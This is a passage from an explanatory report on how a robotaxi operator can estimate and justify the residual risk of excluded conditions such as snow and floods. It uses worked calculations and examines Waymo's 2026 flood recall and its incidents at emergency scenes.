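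The company has to estimate the risk from other conditions as well as snow. *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists snowfall, local heavy rain, flash ice, fog banks, flooding and landslides among the changes that can affect driving. The company can add up its estimates for the conditions it excludes, but it has to treat combinations, such as snow on top of ice, separately.

### Finding the encounter rate

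There seems to be no published figure for how often driverless taxis meet snow. A company can estimate this by comparing its trip times and locations with weather records. If trips were spread evenly over the year, p = 0.00002 would correspond to about ten minutes of snow a year, so the example describes a fleet that works almost entirely in warm cities. Five hours of snow a year would give a p of about 0.0006, nearly 30 times as high. The true figure could be higher still, because people may order more taxis when it snows.

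Published sources of exposure data only partly fill the gap. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points engineers to standard tables, such as those of the German Association of the Automotive Industry. These tables help engineers choose an ISO 26262 exposure class, but neighbouring classes differ by a factor of ten, which is too coarse for this calculation. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* describes two other approaches. De Gelder and colleagues recorded experienced drivers on a set route and used the recordings to estimate how often each type of scenario occurs. The German research project PEGASUS estimated the probability of the environmental conditions that trigger a hazard. Recorded drives work well for common events like a car cutting in, but they miss conditions that don't occur during the recording period,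 such as snow if the drives take place in July.

*Pass-Fail Criteria* allows exposure to be expressed as a rate, such as once per hour, or as a share of driving time. The choice matters for an excluded condition. The company does not send taxis out once snow has settled, so the number of times they exit the operational design domain depends mainly on how often snow begins while they are on the road. One ten-hour snowfall and ten one-hour snowfalls take up the same share of the year, but taxis could be on the road for the start of all ten short snowfalls.

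Accident records cannot supply p either. *Leveraging the GIDAS database for the criticality analysis of automated driving systems* uses a database representative of all German traffic accidents to count how often suspected risk factors were present. If snow appears in 2% of accidents, people might rarely drive in snow but often crash when they do, or they might drive in it a lot and seldom crash. Such records can help estimate s and u, provided the company also knows how much driving took place in snow.

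Even N is uncertain, because a count of passenger trips leaves out empty taxis, which can still hit pedestrians. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. If empty taxis meet snow as often per mile as occupied ones, an estimate based on passenger trips misses nearly half of the exits.

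### Why avoidance and detection fail together

The first estimate assumes that the company avoids 90% of encounters and detects 95% of the remaining exits. Both figures could fall in the same winter.

| Case | a | d | Exits a year | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 0.9 | 0.95 | 52 | 0.18 |
| Forecasts miss more of the snow | 0.5 | 0.95 | 260 | 0.90 |
| The same storms also hamper detection | 0.5 | 0.7 | 260 | 4.1 |

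In the last case the expected harm is about 23 times the first estimate. The drop in avoidance multiplies the harm by five, and the drop in detection multiplies it again by about four and a half.

The forecast and the monitor are likely to fail together because the same kind of snow is hard for both. A broad snow front that takes a day to arrive is easy to forecast, so the taxis are in the depot before it reaches the city. The monitor therefore mostly has to detect snow that the forecast missed. This snow tends to be sudden and local, and it may also fall thickly enough to cover the cameras before the monitor has collected enough readings to recognise it.

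This can make an estimate wrong even if both averages are correct. Suppose 90% of the encounters are forecast and the company avoids them all, while the other 10% come from sudden squalls and it avoids none. Then a is 0.9, and every exit happens in a squall. Suppose also that the monitor would detect about 98% of exits in forecast snow but only 70% in squalls. Averaged across all the snow, d is still 0.95. But the taxis are never out in forecast snow, so the monitor detects only 70% of the exits that happen, and the expected harm is 0.82 a year instead of 0.18.

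*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that how often a safety subsystem succeeds depends on the demands that the rest of the vehicle places on it. For the taxi company, the right value of d is therefore the detection rate in the snow that its forecasts miss.

A storm that makes exits harder to detect can also increase the harm from a missed exit. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) warns that traditional safety monitors often rely on the perception system's output without checking it. Snow on a lens can therefore both lower d and raise u. A monitor that also uses wheel slip or road temperature is less likely to fail at the same time as the cameras. Detected exits may become more dangerous too, because other drivers are sliding and remote staff have a queue of stopped taxis.

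The company should estimate the harm separately for each kind of snowfall and then add the results. If it has little data on sudden squalls, the safety case should use cautious values for them rather than the averages for all snow.

### How many safe stops count as evidence

Suppose the company's records show many stops in snow and no injuries. If each stop harms someone with probability s, the chance of n harm-free stops in a row is (1 − s)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that s is no more than 0.001, the company needs so many harm-free stops that such a run would have at most a 5% chance if s were higher. So it has to solve

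(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives n ≈ 3,000. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after n trials without a harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. At 49 stops a year, the company would need some 60 years. A single injury along the way would raise the requirement to about 4,700 stops.

Even 60 years is optimistic, because the rule assumes that the stops are independent. If 49 taxis stop on the same evening, they share the same software, snow and surrounding drivers. One piece of luck, such as light traffic, may protect them all, so the company learns much less than it would from stops on 49 separate evenings. The rule also assumes that s stays constant, but no taxi fleet will run the same software for 60 years. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, note that software updates and changing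 environments can break this assumption.

Evidence for u seems easier to collect because it requires only 60 undetected exits (3/0.05). At two or three exits a year, that would still take about 23 years, and the company would first have to find out that the exits had happened.

A developer with good pre-launch evidence may need fewer stops. Zhao, Robu and colleagues developed a version of conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a limited prior belief and uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it. In one of their examples, a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. If the developer has grounds to be 90% confident that the vehicles are 100 times safer than humans, 69 million miles are enough, but if it is only 10% confident, it needs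 476 million.

The same calculation works for stops. Suppose the company is already 90% confident that s is no more than 0.0001, which is ten times better than the claim it wants to support. Those are odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. On the most pessimistic assumptions, each harm-free stop multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.999, so the company needs

9 × (0.9999/0.999)ⁿ ≥ 19

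which takes about 830 stops, or 17 years. Starting from 10% confidence, it needs about 5,700 stops and more than a century.

The result therefore depends heavily on whether the company has good grounds for its initial 90% confidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simulations, or from verifying simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. A controller that brings a taxi to a halt may meet that description, but software that picks a safe place to stop on a snowy street is harder to verify.

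Poor records can also undermine the estimate of d. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study what an assessor can conclude from logs that count errors but don't record their type. In their made-up example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. Suppose only 40 of those decisions called for intervention. The monitor then caught 38 of the 40, so d = 0.95. If the log recorded only "four errors", d could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1, and the expected harm in the snow estimate would range from 0.05 to 0.31 a year. Salako and Muhammad find that even attempts to use such data cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

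Even a full log cannot always show whether the monitor needed to intervene, because the intervention changes what happens next. If the vehicle brakes and the outcome is safe, it might also have been safe without braking. Analysts have to reconstruct what the vehicle would have done otherwise, and the answer depends on their model.

### What simulation, test tracks and other cities can add

Because road experience accumulates so slowly, most of the evidence about excluded snow has to come from elsewhere.

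Closed-track tests are best for physical questions. The company can measure a taxi's braking distance on snow and how quickly its monitor detects a snow-covered road. About 60 consecutive detections would support d ≥ 0.95 at 95% confidence, if the tests were independent and the snow resembled what taxis unexpectedly encounter on the road. The company could run those tests within a few weeks. Track tests are less useful for estimating s, because the danger to a stopped taxi comes mostly from other drivers, and the company cannot put unsuspecting drivers on a track.

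Simulation can add traffic and run many thousands of stops. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) used it to look for rare failures in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. The paper defined a failure as coming within a tenth of a second of a collision, and found one in roughly every 10,000 simulations, or one every 1,250 miles. OpenPilot's vision system was highly uncertain about the lane edges and the vehicles ahead in heavy rain or direct sunlight. Such results help engineers find weaknesses they might never have encountered on the road. But the failure rate applies to the simulated traffic and weather, so an error in simulating either affects the estimate.

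Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that engineers still lack rigorous ways to turn the gap between simulation and reality into a measure of risk. They also explain that covering a wide range of test scenarios does not by itself give the residual risk, which also depends on how often each scenario occurs. Suppose tests suggest that stops in light snow are harmless and that one in 100 stops in heavy snow injures someone. If heavy snow accounts for a tenth of the exits, s, the probability that an exit injures someone, is 0.001. If it accounts for half, s is 0.005, even though the test results are the same.

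A fleet in a city with long winters can provide data from real snow and real traffic, and may collect 3,000 stops in a few seasons. Its braking distances should apply well to a warm city if the tyres and the snow are similar. The behaviour of other drivers may differ, since people who drive in snow every winter fit suitable tyres and leave more room, and drivers in a warm city may do neither. The company could use the snowy city's figure for s as a lower estimate and raise it for the warm city, but it would have to justify the size of the increase.

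Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on staged deployment, in which a developer starts with little driving and expands as evidence of safe operation accumulates. This limits harm while there is little evidence. The approach works slowly for snow that is excluded from the operational design domain, because a small fleet in a warm city may encounter no snow during the first stage.

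### How the estimate can mislead

Even a low encounter rate can produce frequent encounters in a large fleet. At one encounter per 50,000 trips, a passenger who took two rides a day would expect one in about 68 years, while a fleet that makes half a million trips a week would expect one about every 17 hours. With the same inputs, the invented taxi company would expect one injury in about 100 years, and the large fleet would expect one every five or six years.

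A fleet can also outgrow its safety case without any change to the vehicles. According to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report, Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 less than two years later. If p and the other inputs stay the same, expected harm also rises tenfold. Failures from rare software faults become more frequent as the fleet grows, too. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. In a fleet of 3,000 taxis in constant use, one such fault would cause a failure about every 20 months.

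The annual average also hides how unevenly snow arrives. If it snows in only one winter out of ten, an average of 52 exits a year means 520 in that winter and none in the other nine. The winters without snow provide no evidence of how the fleet copes with it. In the snowy winter, the company should expect about 1.8 injuries, compared with the annual average of 0.18, even before allowing for an overloaded control centre.

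The encounter rate will also change. Herger (2026) reports in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that Waymo launched in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026, which brought it to 13 metropolitan areas. Denver is much snowier than Tampa. If one trip in 20 moved to a city with five hours of snow a year, the overall p in the example and the expected harm would both more than double. A warming climate may reduce snow in some places, but it can also bring heavier downpours, so a company that lowers its snow estimate may have to raise its flood estimate.

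An average over the whole fleet can hide a much higher risk to some people. In the first estimate, the expected harm is about seven injuries per billion trips. Suppose all the exits happen on the roads to one hillside district, which accounts for one trip in 1,000. The risk on those trips is then 1,000 times the average, and the people affected may include residents who never use the taxis. The company could suspend service to that district whenever the temperature falls below freezing, with little effect on the rest of its business, but it would see a reason to do so only if it estimated the risk by area.

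The formula also leaves out false alarms. Suppose one trip in 10,000 ends in a needless stop on a dry road, and such a stop is a tenth as dangerous as a stop in snow. The fleet would then make 2,600 needless stops a year, causing 0.26 injuries, more than all its snow exits combined. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes judging a monitor on the safety it adds, the dangers that remain despite it, and how much it reduces availability, the vehicle's ability to do its job.

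### Deriving the domain from the risk

Several published methods use the estimated risk to decide where the ODD should end, instead of choosing the exclusions first and then estimating the risk that remains. Cho (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems*, treats each relevant condition as a dimension of a space and looks for the boundary at which the risk stops being acceptable. Cho demonstrated the method on a simple forward collision avoidance system. Smart, Stetson and Jesudesan (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Assessment with Fully Quantified ODDs*, express the risk of an ODD as a sum over the scenarios it contains, so a developer has to specify every scenario.

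Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance trace hazards back to measurable conditions using a fault tree, a diagram of the events that can combine to produce a hazard. They classify falling snow by visibility, calling it heavy when visibility is below half a kilometre. They list a snow-covered surface separately, among the conditions that affect braking, much as the standard taxonomies separate rain from water on the road.

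Lee, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed procedure in a patent, *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain*. They object to the common practice of choosing an area for business reasons, testing there with safety drivers, and then claiming the whole area however often those drivers had to intervene. Their method calculates a risk for every route under every set of environmental conditions:

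risk = sum over object types of (severity × exposure × likelihood of failure)

Severity is the expected loss if the ADS fails to react properly to an object, exposure is how often the object appears on the route, and likelihood is the chance that the ADS fails. Developers estimate exposure by surveying the roads and update it as they collect more data. The ODD consists of the combinations of route and conditions whose risk is below a threshold. Each combination has to meet the threshold on its own, so a safe motorway cannot make up for a dangerous hill, as it could if risk were averaged across the fleet.

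The product can be low even when the ADS has a serious weakness. Suppose that failing to react to a pedestrian costs $5 million. On a city route with 20 pedestrians, an ADS that fails once in a million encounters has a risk of $100 per trip. On a motorway where the ADS encounters a pedestrian on one trip in 1,000, an ADS that fails once in 100 encounters has a risk of $50 per trip. The motorway gets the better score, although the ADS there is 10,000 times more likely to fail to react to a person who has got out of a broken-down car. Lee and colleagues themselves say that a system with poor pedestrian detection could qualify for divided highways. A developer who uses the method should therefore also set a minimum standard of performance for every type of object that could be involved in a fatal collision. The patent also allows developers to base severity on insurance payouts or business strategy,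 which are poor measures of the value of a life.

These methods estimate the risk of driving in a condition, but excluding the condition also leaves some risk, and the company should compare the two. If it offered service in snow, all 520 trips would go ahead. Excluding snow leaves 0.18 expected harms, equivalent to one injury per 2,900 of those trips. Including snow would make people safer only if a taxi designed for snow had a lower injury rate than that. In the third case, where avoidance and detection both fail, the rate is about one injury per 130 trips, so a less capable snow taxi could still be safer than a fleet that excludes snow.

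The comparison also has to include the passengers whose trips the company cancels, 468 a year in the first estimate. Some will stay at home, but others will walk or drive through the same snow, and any injuries they suffer do not appear in the company's figures.

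## Flooded roads: an exclusion tested by events

In 2026, Waymo faced the same kind of problem with floods that the invented taxi company faced with snow, and public records show a good deal about what went wrong. Five things could have kept its vehicles out of deep water or limited the harm: a forecast that kept them off the road, a map limit that closed streets likely to flood, detection of the water, a decision to stop, and a safe place to stop.

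### San Antonio, 20 April

Heavy rain fell on San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April, two months after Waymo began operating there. KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026) puts the rainfall at the city's airport at 4.42 inches (112 mm). An empty Waymo vehicle drove onto a flooded road, and the water carried it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and Waymo suspended service in the city.

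Waymo later had to describe the event to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the road had a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit and that the vehicle "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Detection therefore worked, and the failure came afterwards. Either the software did not determine that the vehicle had to stop, or it did but failed to stop the vehicle. Loba and colleagues treat these as separate claims in their truck example, but Waymo does not distinguish between them. Its account is still strong evidence that the decision failed, because Waymo had the vehicle's data and no reason to invent a fault in its own software.

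Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank. One guess is that engineers trying to limit false alarms may have let the vehicle slow down and carry on when its estimate of the water's depth was uncertain, because stopping on a faster road is itself dangerous. A needless stop could lead to a rear-end crash, and with the braking figures assumed for the taxi company, a vehicle needs about 36 metres to stop from 64 km/h on a wet road, compared with 16 metres from 40 km/h.

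There is less evidence about the forecast and the map. On the same day, Waymo restricted operations when and where faster roads had a higher risk of flooding. Its earlier limits had not kept this vehicle away, but the published accounts do not show which forecasts Waymo had or whether an official flood warning was in force.

Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater near McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive about two weeks earlier. Waymo's chronology for the regulator starts on 20 April and omits this incident, so it doesn't show whether the company tightened its limits after the first stranding. The two events may have had different causes, but the first had already shown that a vehicle could end up in floodwater in that city.

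### A recall without a final remedy

On 24 April, Waymo's internal Safety Board decided to recall the software. The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems, all in vehicles capable of driverless operation. Waymo estimated that 100% had the defect, and said that on higher-speed roads a vehicle "may slow but not stop" when it detects a potentially untraversable flooded lane. Because the vehicles shared the defect, a single storm could trigger it in many of them at once.

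Waymo had already applied an interim remedy to the whole fleet on 20 April, using weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a vehicle might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. In the snow estimate's terms, this raised avoidance (*a*), but Waymo described no change to detection (*d*). If *a* rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the number of encounters halves, but a vehicle that still meets a flood is in as much danger as before.

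In a statement quoted by Traffic Technology Today, Waymo said it was also working on "additional software safeguards". NHTSA's acknowledgement of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the remedy as "not supplied", and the agency requires Waymo to describe one in an amended report.

No such amendment for floods appears to have been published by late November. By contrast, the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), about Waymo vehicles driving into freeway construction zones, is dated 17 June, and Waymo submitted a new version just 15 days later.

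Waymo's final remedy for the flood defect was probably still outstanding seven months after the vehicle went into the creek. On 23 November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) still described only tighter weather limits and further safeguards in development. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) mentions a software update after San Antonio, which could suggest that Waymo fixed the defect in the spring, but the update that NHTSA describes is the interim one, which changed the weather limits and the maps.

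### Atlanta, 20 May

One month after Waymo introduced the interim limits, a downpour flooded streets and part of a downtown highway in Atlanta, Georgia. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas ahead of potentially* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo got stuck and the company later recovered it. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a vehicle standing in water almost up to its headlights. Waymo said that only one vehicle needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

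The most detailed account comes from a passenger, Rachael Knudsen, who works for the newspaper as a videographer. Her usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours because her taxi got stuck three times. The last column of this table is an inference from what she saw:

| Place | What happened | Step that probably failed |
|---|---|---|
| Church car park | The taxi tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded car park. A Waymo agent reversed it out. | Stopping place |
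| Road near Morehouse College | The taxi entered floodwater at normal speed, jerked and stopped for 5 to 10 minutes, then drove out by itself. | Detection |
| Under a bridge near Mechanicsville | The taxi took the right-hand lane, which had more water than the left, and got stuck. An agent reversed it out. | Detection of depth, or the decision about which lane to use |

In the first incident, the taxi was searching for a safe place to stop and selected a flooded location. This is a serious problem for any safety case that relies on a minimal risk manoeuvre.

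The vehicle in San Antonio had slowed down before it reached the water, but the taxi in the second incident did not, which suggests that its software did not detect the water at all. If so, a remedy that made vehicles stop after detecting a flood would not have helped. The evidence is one passenger's account, though. She could see the water and feel the taxi's speed, but she could not tell what the software had detected.

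The taxi continued its trip after leaving the flooded car park and drove into another flood about 15 minutes later. Waymo tells California's transport regulator in its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) that when one vehicle meets an unplanned road closure, the company can quickly route the rest of the fleet away. The flooded car park was similar evidence that the surrounding streets might also be flooded, and the software or the staff could have used it to end the trip.

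Waymo aimed the interim limits at higher-speed roads, which do not include a church car park. The newspaper does not give the speed limits at the other two places. Knudsen's trip therefore shows that the interim limits covered too little, but it does not prove that they failed to do what Waymo designed them to do.

### Whether the flood came before the warning

Waymo blamed the "unpredicted and rapid nature of this storm" and said Atlanta flooded before a flash flood advisory went out. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports this as the company's claim and does not compare it with the times of the National Weather Service's alerts. The order of events is plausible, but nobody in the coverage independently confirms it.

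An argument that relies on official warnings is weakened whether the warning came before or after the flood. If it came after, it was too late to keep vehicles out of the water, and if it came before, Waymo still had vehicles on flooded streets despite having the warning.

Suppose an underpass floods 20 minutes after a cloudburst begins. The hypothetical taxi company needs 50 minutes to recall its taxis, so it would have to start the recall 30 minutes before the rain. A warning issued after the rain starts might come in time for some taxis, but not all of them.

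Warnings can still help with storms that develop more slowly. On 25 December 2025, Waymo paused its service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper that official alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring.

However, Waymo (2022) noted that existing weather tools are often too imprecise to reflect conditions where its vehicles drive, partly because weather stations are typically at airports. A safety case therefore has to rely on the vehicle to detect floods that forecasts miss.

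Roads can flood without bad weather, for example when a water main bursts. The Atlanta newspaper asked Waymo how a vehicle would respond in that case, and the company did not answer the question. Avoiding the water would depend on the vehicle alone, and the incidents in San Antonio and Atlanta cast doubt on its ability to recognise a flood and stop.

### San Francisco in November

Waymo had more notice of the storm that reached San Francisco on 18 November. The city centre received 58.7 mm of rain, close to its average of 66 mm for all of November, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). A Waymo spokesperson said the company had monitored the storm for hours beforehand, reduced the number of vehicles in service and stayed in contact with local emergency managers.

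Waymo paused the service around 11 a.m., but some vehicles had already stopped in flooded streets. San Francisco's mayor counted at least five. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported that one temporarily blocked the junction of Oak and Cole streets, while another was disabled and blocking traffic on Bayshore Boulevard.

The forecast gave Waymo enough warning to act, so the failure at this step was in the company's response. Cutting a fleet by half, for example, should roughly halve the number of vehicles that encounter a flood, but it does not protect those that do. Waymo's published account omits both the size of the cut and the number of vehicles still on the road, so readers cannot calculate what share of them got stuck.

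The evidence about detection is mixed. Engadget described the vehicles as seemingly "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. If a vehicle recognised deep water and stopped, its detection and decision-making worked better than they had in San Antonio, but if the water disabled it, they may have failed again. Reporters' descriptions and street videos do not establish which happened to every vehicle.

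The vehicles stopped in poor places. At Oak and Cole, the vehicle blocked the lane with the least water, which was the best way through. Another passenger's taxi stopped at the flooded junction of Fell Street and Masonic Avenue. According to Infobae, staff tried and failed for half an hour before they moved it remotely to the right-hand lane. Waymo had told the Californian regulator that its agents can reposition a vehicle remotely only in "very limited circumstances", at very low speed and over a very short distance. Remote help may eventually clear a junction, but a safety case cannot assume that it will do so before an ambulance needs to pass.

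Waymo acted before the next storm arrived. On Sunday 22 November, it announced that it would pause its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. the next day. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026) lists the company's reasons as severe forecasts, unusually high tides and public safety advisories. A full pause protects the fleet even if its vehicles cannot recognise deep water. But pausing in advance depends on a forecast, and it would not have protected the vehicles in Atlanta if that storm was as unpredictable as Waymo said.

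### Whether flooding was inside the domain

California requires Waymo to describe the ODD of its driverless service. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) says that the ODD includes "all rain, fog, and other conditions". The only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the roadway, and it does not mention flooding. A copy dated 14 August 2026, almost four months after the San Antonio incident, has the same weather limits that California's vehicle regulator approved in 2025.

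The document covers only California, so it doesn't establish what the ODD was in Texas or Georgia. But it is the clearest public guide to how Waymo defines its limits, and it can be read in two ways.

On the first reading, flooded roads are inside the ODD and the vehicles handled them badly. The statement includes every type of roadway the service can reach, and it excludes snow and ice but not floods, so ISO's rule on included zones would put flooded streets inside the ODD. The words "all rain" would not be enough to include them, because the standard taxonomies treat water on the road as a property of the road surface, but "other conditions" is broad and could cover them.

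Waymo has also said that its software is designed to handle flooding. In December 2025, a spokesperson said that its vehicles distinguish puddles from flooded roads, stop before deep water and turn round, and that further checks should stop a vehicle that enters a flooded section anyway (Samuels, *My Car Is Driving In the Middle Of It*, 2025). The spokesperson was responding to a video of a taxi that briefly entered a flooded car park near San Francisco, then turned round and drove out. If flooding is inside the ODD, Waymo's safety case has to show that these measures work reliably, and the San Antonio incident is a direct counterexample.

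On the second reading, the ODD excludes deep floods, but Waymo did not keep its vehicles out of them. The California statement allows the company to restrict operations "in certain weather conditions" without listing them. The interim remedy excluded "additional" operating conditions, which suggests that some were already excluded. Waymo (2019) also wrote that there are environmental conditions that "no driver, human or technology, should drive in", and floodwater deep enough to carry a car away is surely one of them.

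Under this reading, Waymo must still deal with floods. According to the statement, if a vehicle meets conditions outside its operating parameters, the automated driving system "is designed to be capable of achieving a minimal risk condition". The San Antonio vehicle, however, detected the water and drove on. Under UL 4600, Waymo would also have to justify the exclusion, including for vehicles that meet water without warning.

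The most sensible interpretation combines parts of both. Turning back at a flooded street is an ordinary part of driving in a city with storms, while driving through deep water is outside what the vehicle can do. The hazard of entering deep water then belongs in the safety case wherever Waymo draws the boundary. The wording matters more to regulators and the public, who cannot tell from "all rain, fog, and other conditions" what the vehicles are supposed to do at a flooded underpass.

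Snow may soon test an exclusion that Waymo does state explicitly in California. Denver, which Waymo added in September, averages about 56 inches of snow a year, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. In late November, Waymo was still testing its vehicles in winter conditions.

### Whether "outside the domain" works as a defence

Waymo did not use this defence in its recall report or in the statements to reporters discussed here, so the recall is only indirect evidence about whether the defence would work.

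The recall shows that a vehicle's behavior in a condition it should have avoided can be a safety defect. Waymo defined the defect as slowing without stopping, which is a fault in how the software responds to water. The company called its new weather limits interim and promised another remedy, which suggests that it did not treat the exclusion as a complete answer. This fits the rule that excluding a condition does not justify ignoring its hazards.

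In its letter, the regulator acknowledged a recall that Waymo had already decided to carry out, and asked for an amended report because Waymo had yet to describe the final remedy. The regulator did not rule on whether floods were inside the ODD on 20 April. It also did not decide whether a permanent exclusion with strong enough enforcement could count as a remedy, since Waymo did not propose one.

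The recall also leaves open who would have been liable if a passenger had drowned. A court might treat the ODD as relevant to what Waymo had promised, or it might care only that the vehicle detected dangerous water and drove in. Waymo tightened its limits after the accident, so the new limits cannot show that the vehicle was outside its ODD at the time.

### What a good safety record can establish

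Waymo's broader defence is its safety record. The company states in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) that its vehicles have fewer crashes involving injuries or airbag deployments than human benchmarks on surface streets. The Los Angeles Times analysed data from the federal regulator and found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo vehicles caused no injuries. These results are relevant to whether cities should allow the service because, if the comparison is sound, withdrawing the service completely could lead to more injuries as people return to driving themselves.

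A fleet's average crash rate is much weaker evidence of its safety in a rare condition than of its safety overall. Suppose a fleet has 100 injury crashes a year on trips where human drivers would have 500. On the 1,000 of those trips that involve deep water, the fleet has 20 crashes and human drivers would have one. The fleet then has one-fifth as many crashes as human drivers overall, but 20 times as many in floods. These invented figures show that a good overall record does not rule out a high risk in floods.

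Crash comparisons can also hide the problem, depending on which outcomes they count. An empty car washed into a creek injures nobody, and neither does a stalled taxi blocking a flooded junction, unless someone hits it or it delays an ambulance. Such events might barely change the comparison, but the same software error could have been fatal if the San Antonio vehicle had been carrying a passenger.

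Weather pauses also complicate the comparison, because a parked fleet has no crashes during a storm while some human drivers are still on the road. If the human benchmark includes those storm days, part of the fleet's advantage comes from not offering rides in bad weather. The pauses make people safer if they stay home, but they are not evidence that the vehicles can handle floods.

A reviewer judging the flood exclusion would need to know how often Waymo's vehicles meet deep water, how often they detect it and stop in time, and where they stop. A comparison with human drivers, who also drive into floods, would need the same information about them. Waymo could compile its own figures from vehicle logs, local flood records and reports of stranded cars, but neither its recall report nor its ODD statement contains them.

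## Fires, police cordons, power cuts and armed conflict

A taxi company can at least measure the weather. A police cordon, a building fire or a power cut can appear within minutes on a dry, mapped street that the taxis have used all day, and the runtime monitor's readings may all still be within limits.

People create or control most of these conditions. A police officer decides where a cordon runs, moves it as the situation changes and waves some cars through. One advantage over weather is that somebody knows where the closed area is and can tell the company. Until then, the area may have no visible edge, and a human driver has to infer one from flashing lights, hoses on the road or an officer's shout.

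Some police cordons move. On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers slowed traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris, using a "traffic break", in which patrol cars hold back everyone behind them. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that a driverless Waymo tried to get round the patrol cars until officers blocked its path, and then stayed back with the other traffic. A map of closed roads would not have helped, because the cordon was moving along the freeway with the patrol cars.

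Stopping is less effective as a fallback at a fire scene, because a stopped self-driving taxi can keep a fire crew from reaching the building. UL 4600 keeps fire scenes within the scope of the safety case even if the company refuses pickups there.

### Fire scenes and police stops

The San Francisco Fire Department complained about robotaxis at emergency scenes in 2022 and 2023, and counted 74 incidents, according to Koopman and Widen. The fleets and their software have changed since then, but similar reports have continued.

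In the months before California's new emergency rules took effect, the television station KABC reported that a Waymo with at least one passenger apparently took a wrong turn on Melrose Avenue in Hollywood, passed emergency flares and entered an area that the fire department had blocked off. Witnesses told the station that the car stayed for about 10 minutes before it made a U-turn and left, according to The Western Journal's *Another Self-Driving Car Goes Rogue in California*. The flares visibly marked the edge of the scene, so either the software did not recognise them or it did not treat them as a reason to stay out.

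A police arrest in Los Angeles in December 2025 is better documented, because it was filmed and both the police and Waymo commented on it. Jalopnik's *Waymo Robotaxi Casually Cruises Through Felony Stop In Progress* describes officers with guns drawn, a white pickup truck stopped in the junction and its driver on the ground. Police had blocked the far side of the junction. The Waymo, which was carrying a passenger, turned left at the end of a yellow light, drove past the truck and slowed almost to a stop. As officers shouted at it to keep moving, its right-hand indicator came on briefly, so it may have been trying to pull over.

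A Waymo self-driving taxi drove through a police scene before police had blocked the whole intersection, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo self-driving taxi drives through police scene*. Waymo said the vehicle was near the arrest for "no more than 15 seconds" and then turned into an open area where other vehicles were driving. The police said the vehicle did not affect their tactics, and they closed the intersection afterwards.

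Excluding closed streets would not have kept this taxi away, because its route was still open. It would have had to recognise the danger from the scene itself, perhaps from several patrol cars stopped around one vehicle with their lights flashing, and wait before the junction. If it was trying to pull over, it was doing what developers usually want when a vehicle's software is uncertain, but stopping beside an armed arrest would have kept the passenger in the line of fire for longer.

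In Austin, Texas, around 1 March 2026, a Waymo standing across a road blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Waymo said that the vehicle was heading for a pickup near the shooting. Jalopnik's *Waymo Blocks Ambulance From Reaching Mass Shooting* suggests that the delay may have cost lives, but gives no evidence for this and does not say how long the delay was. A taxi outside a cordon can still delay ambulances and fire engines, because they arrive along streets that are still open. A company that closes the scene on its map must therefore also consider the approach roads.

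### California's emergency-zone instructions

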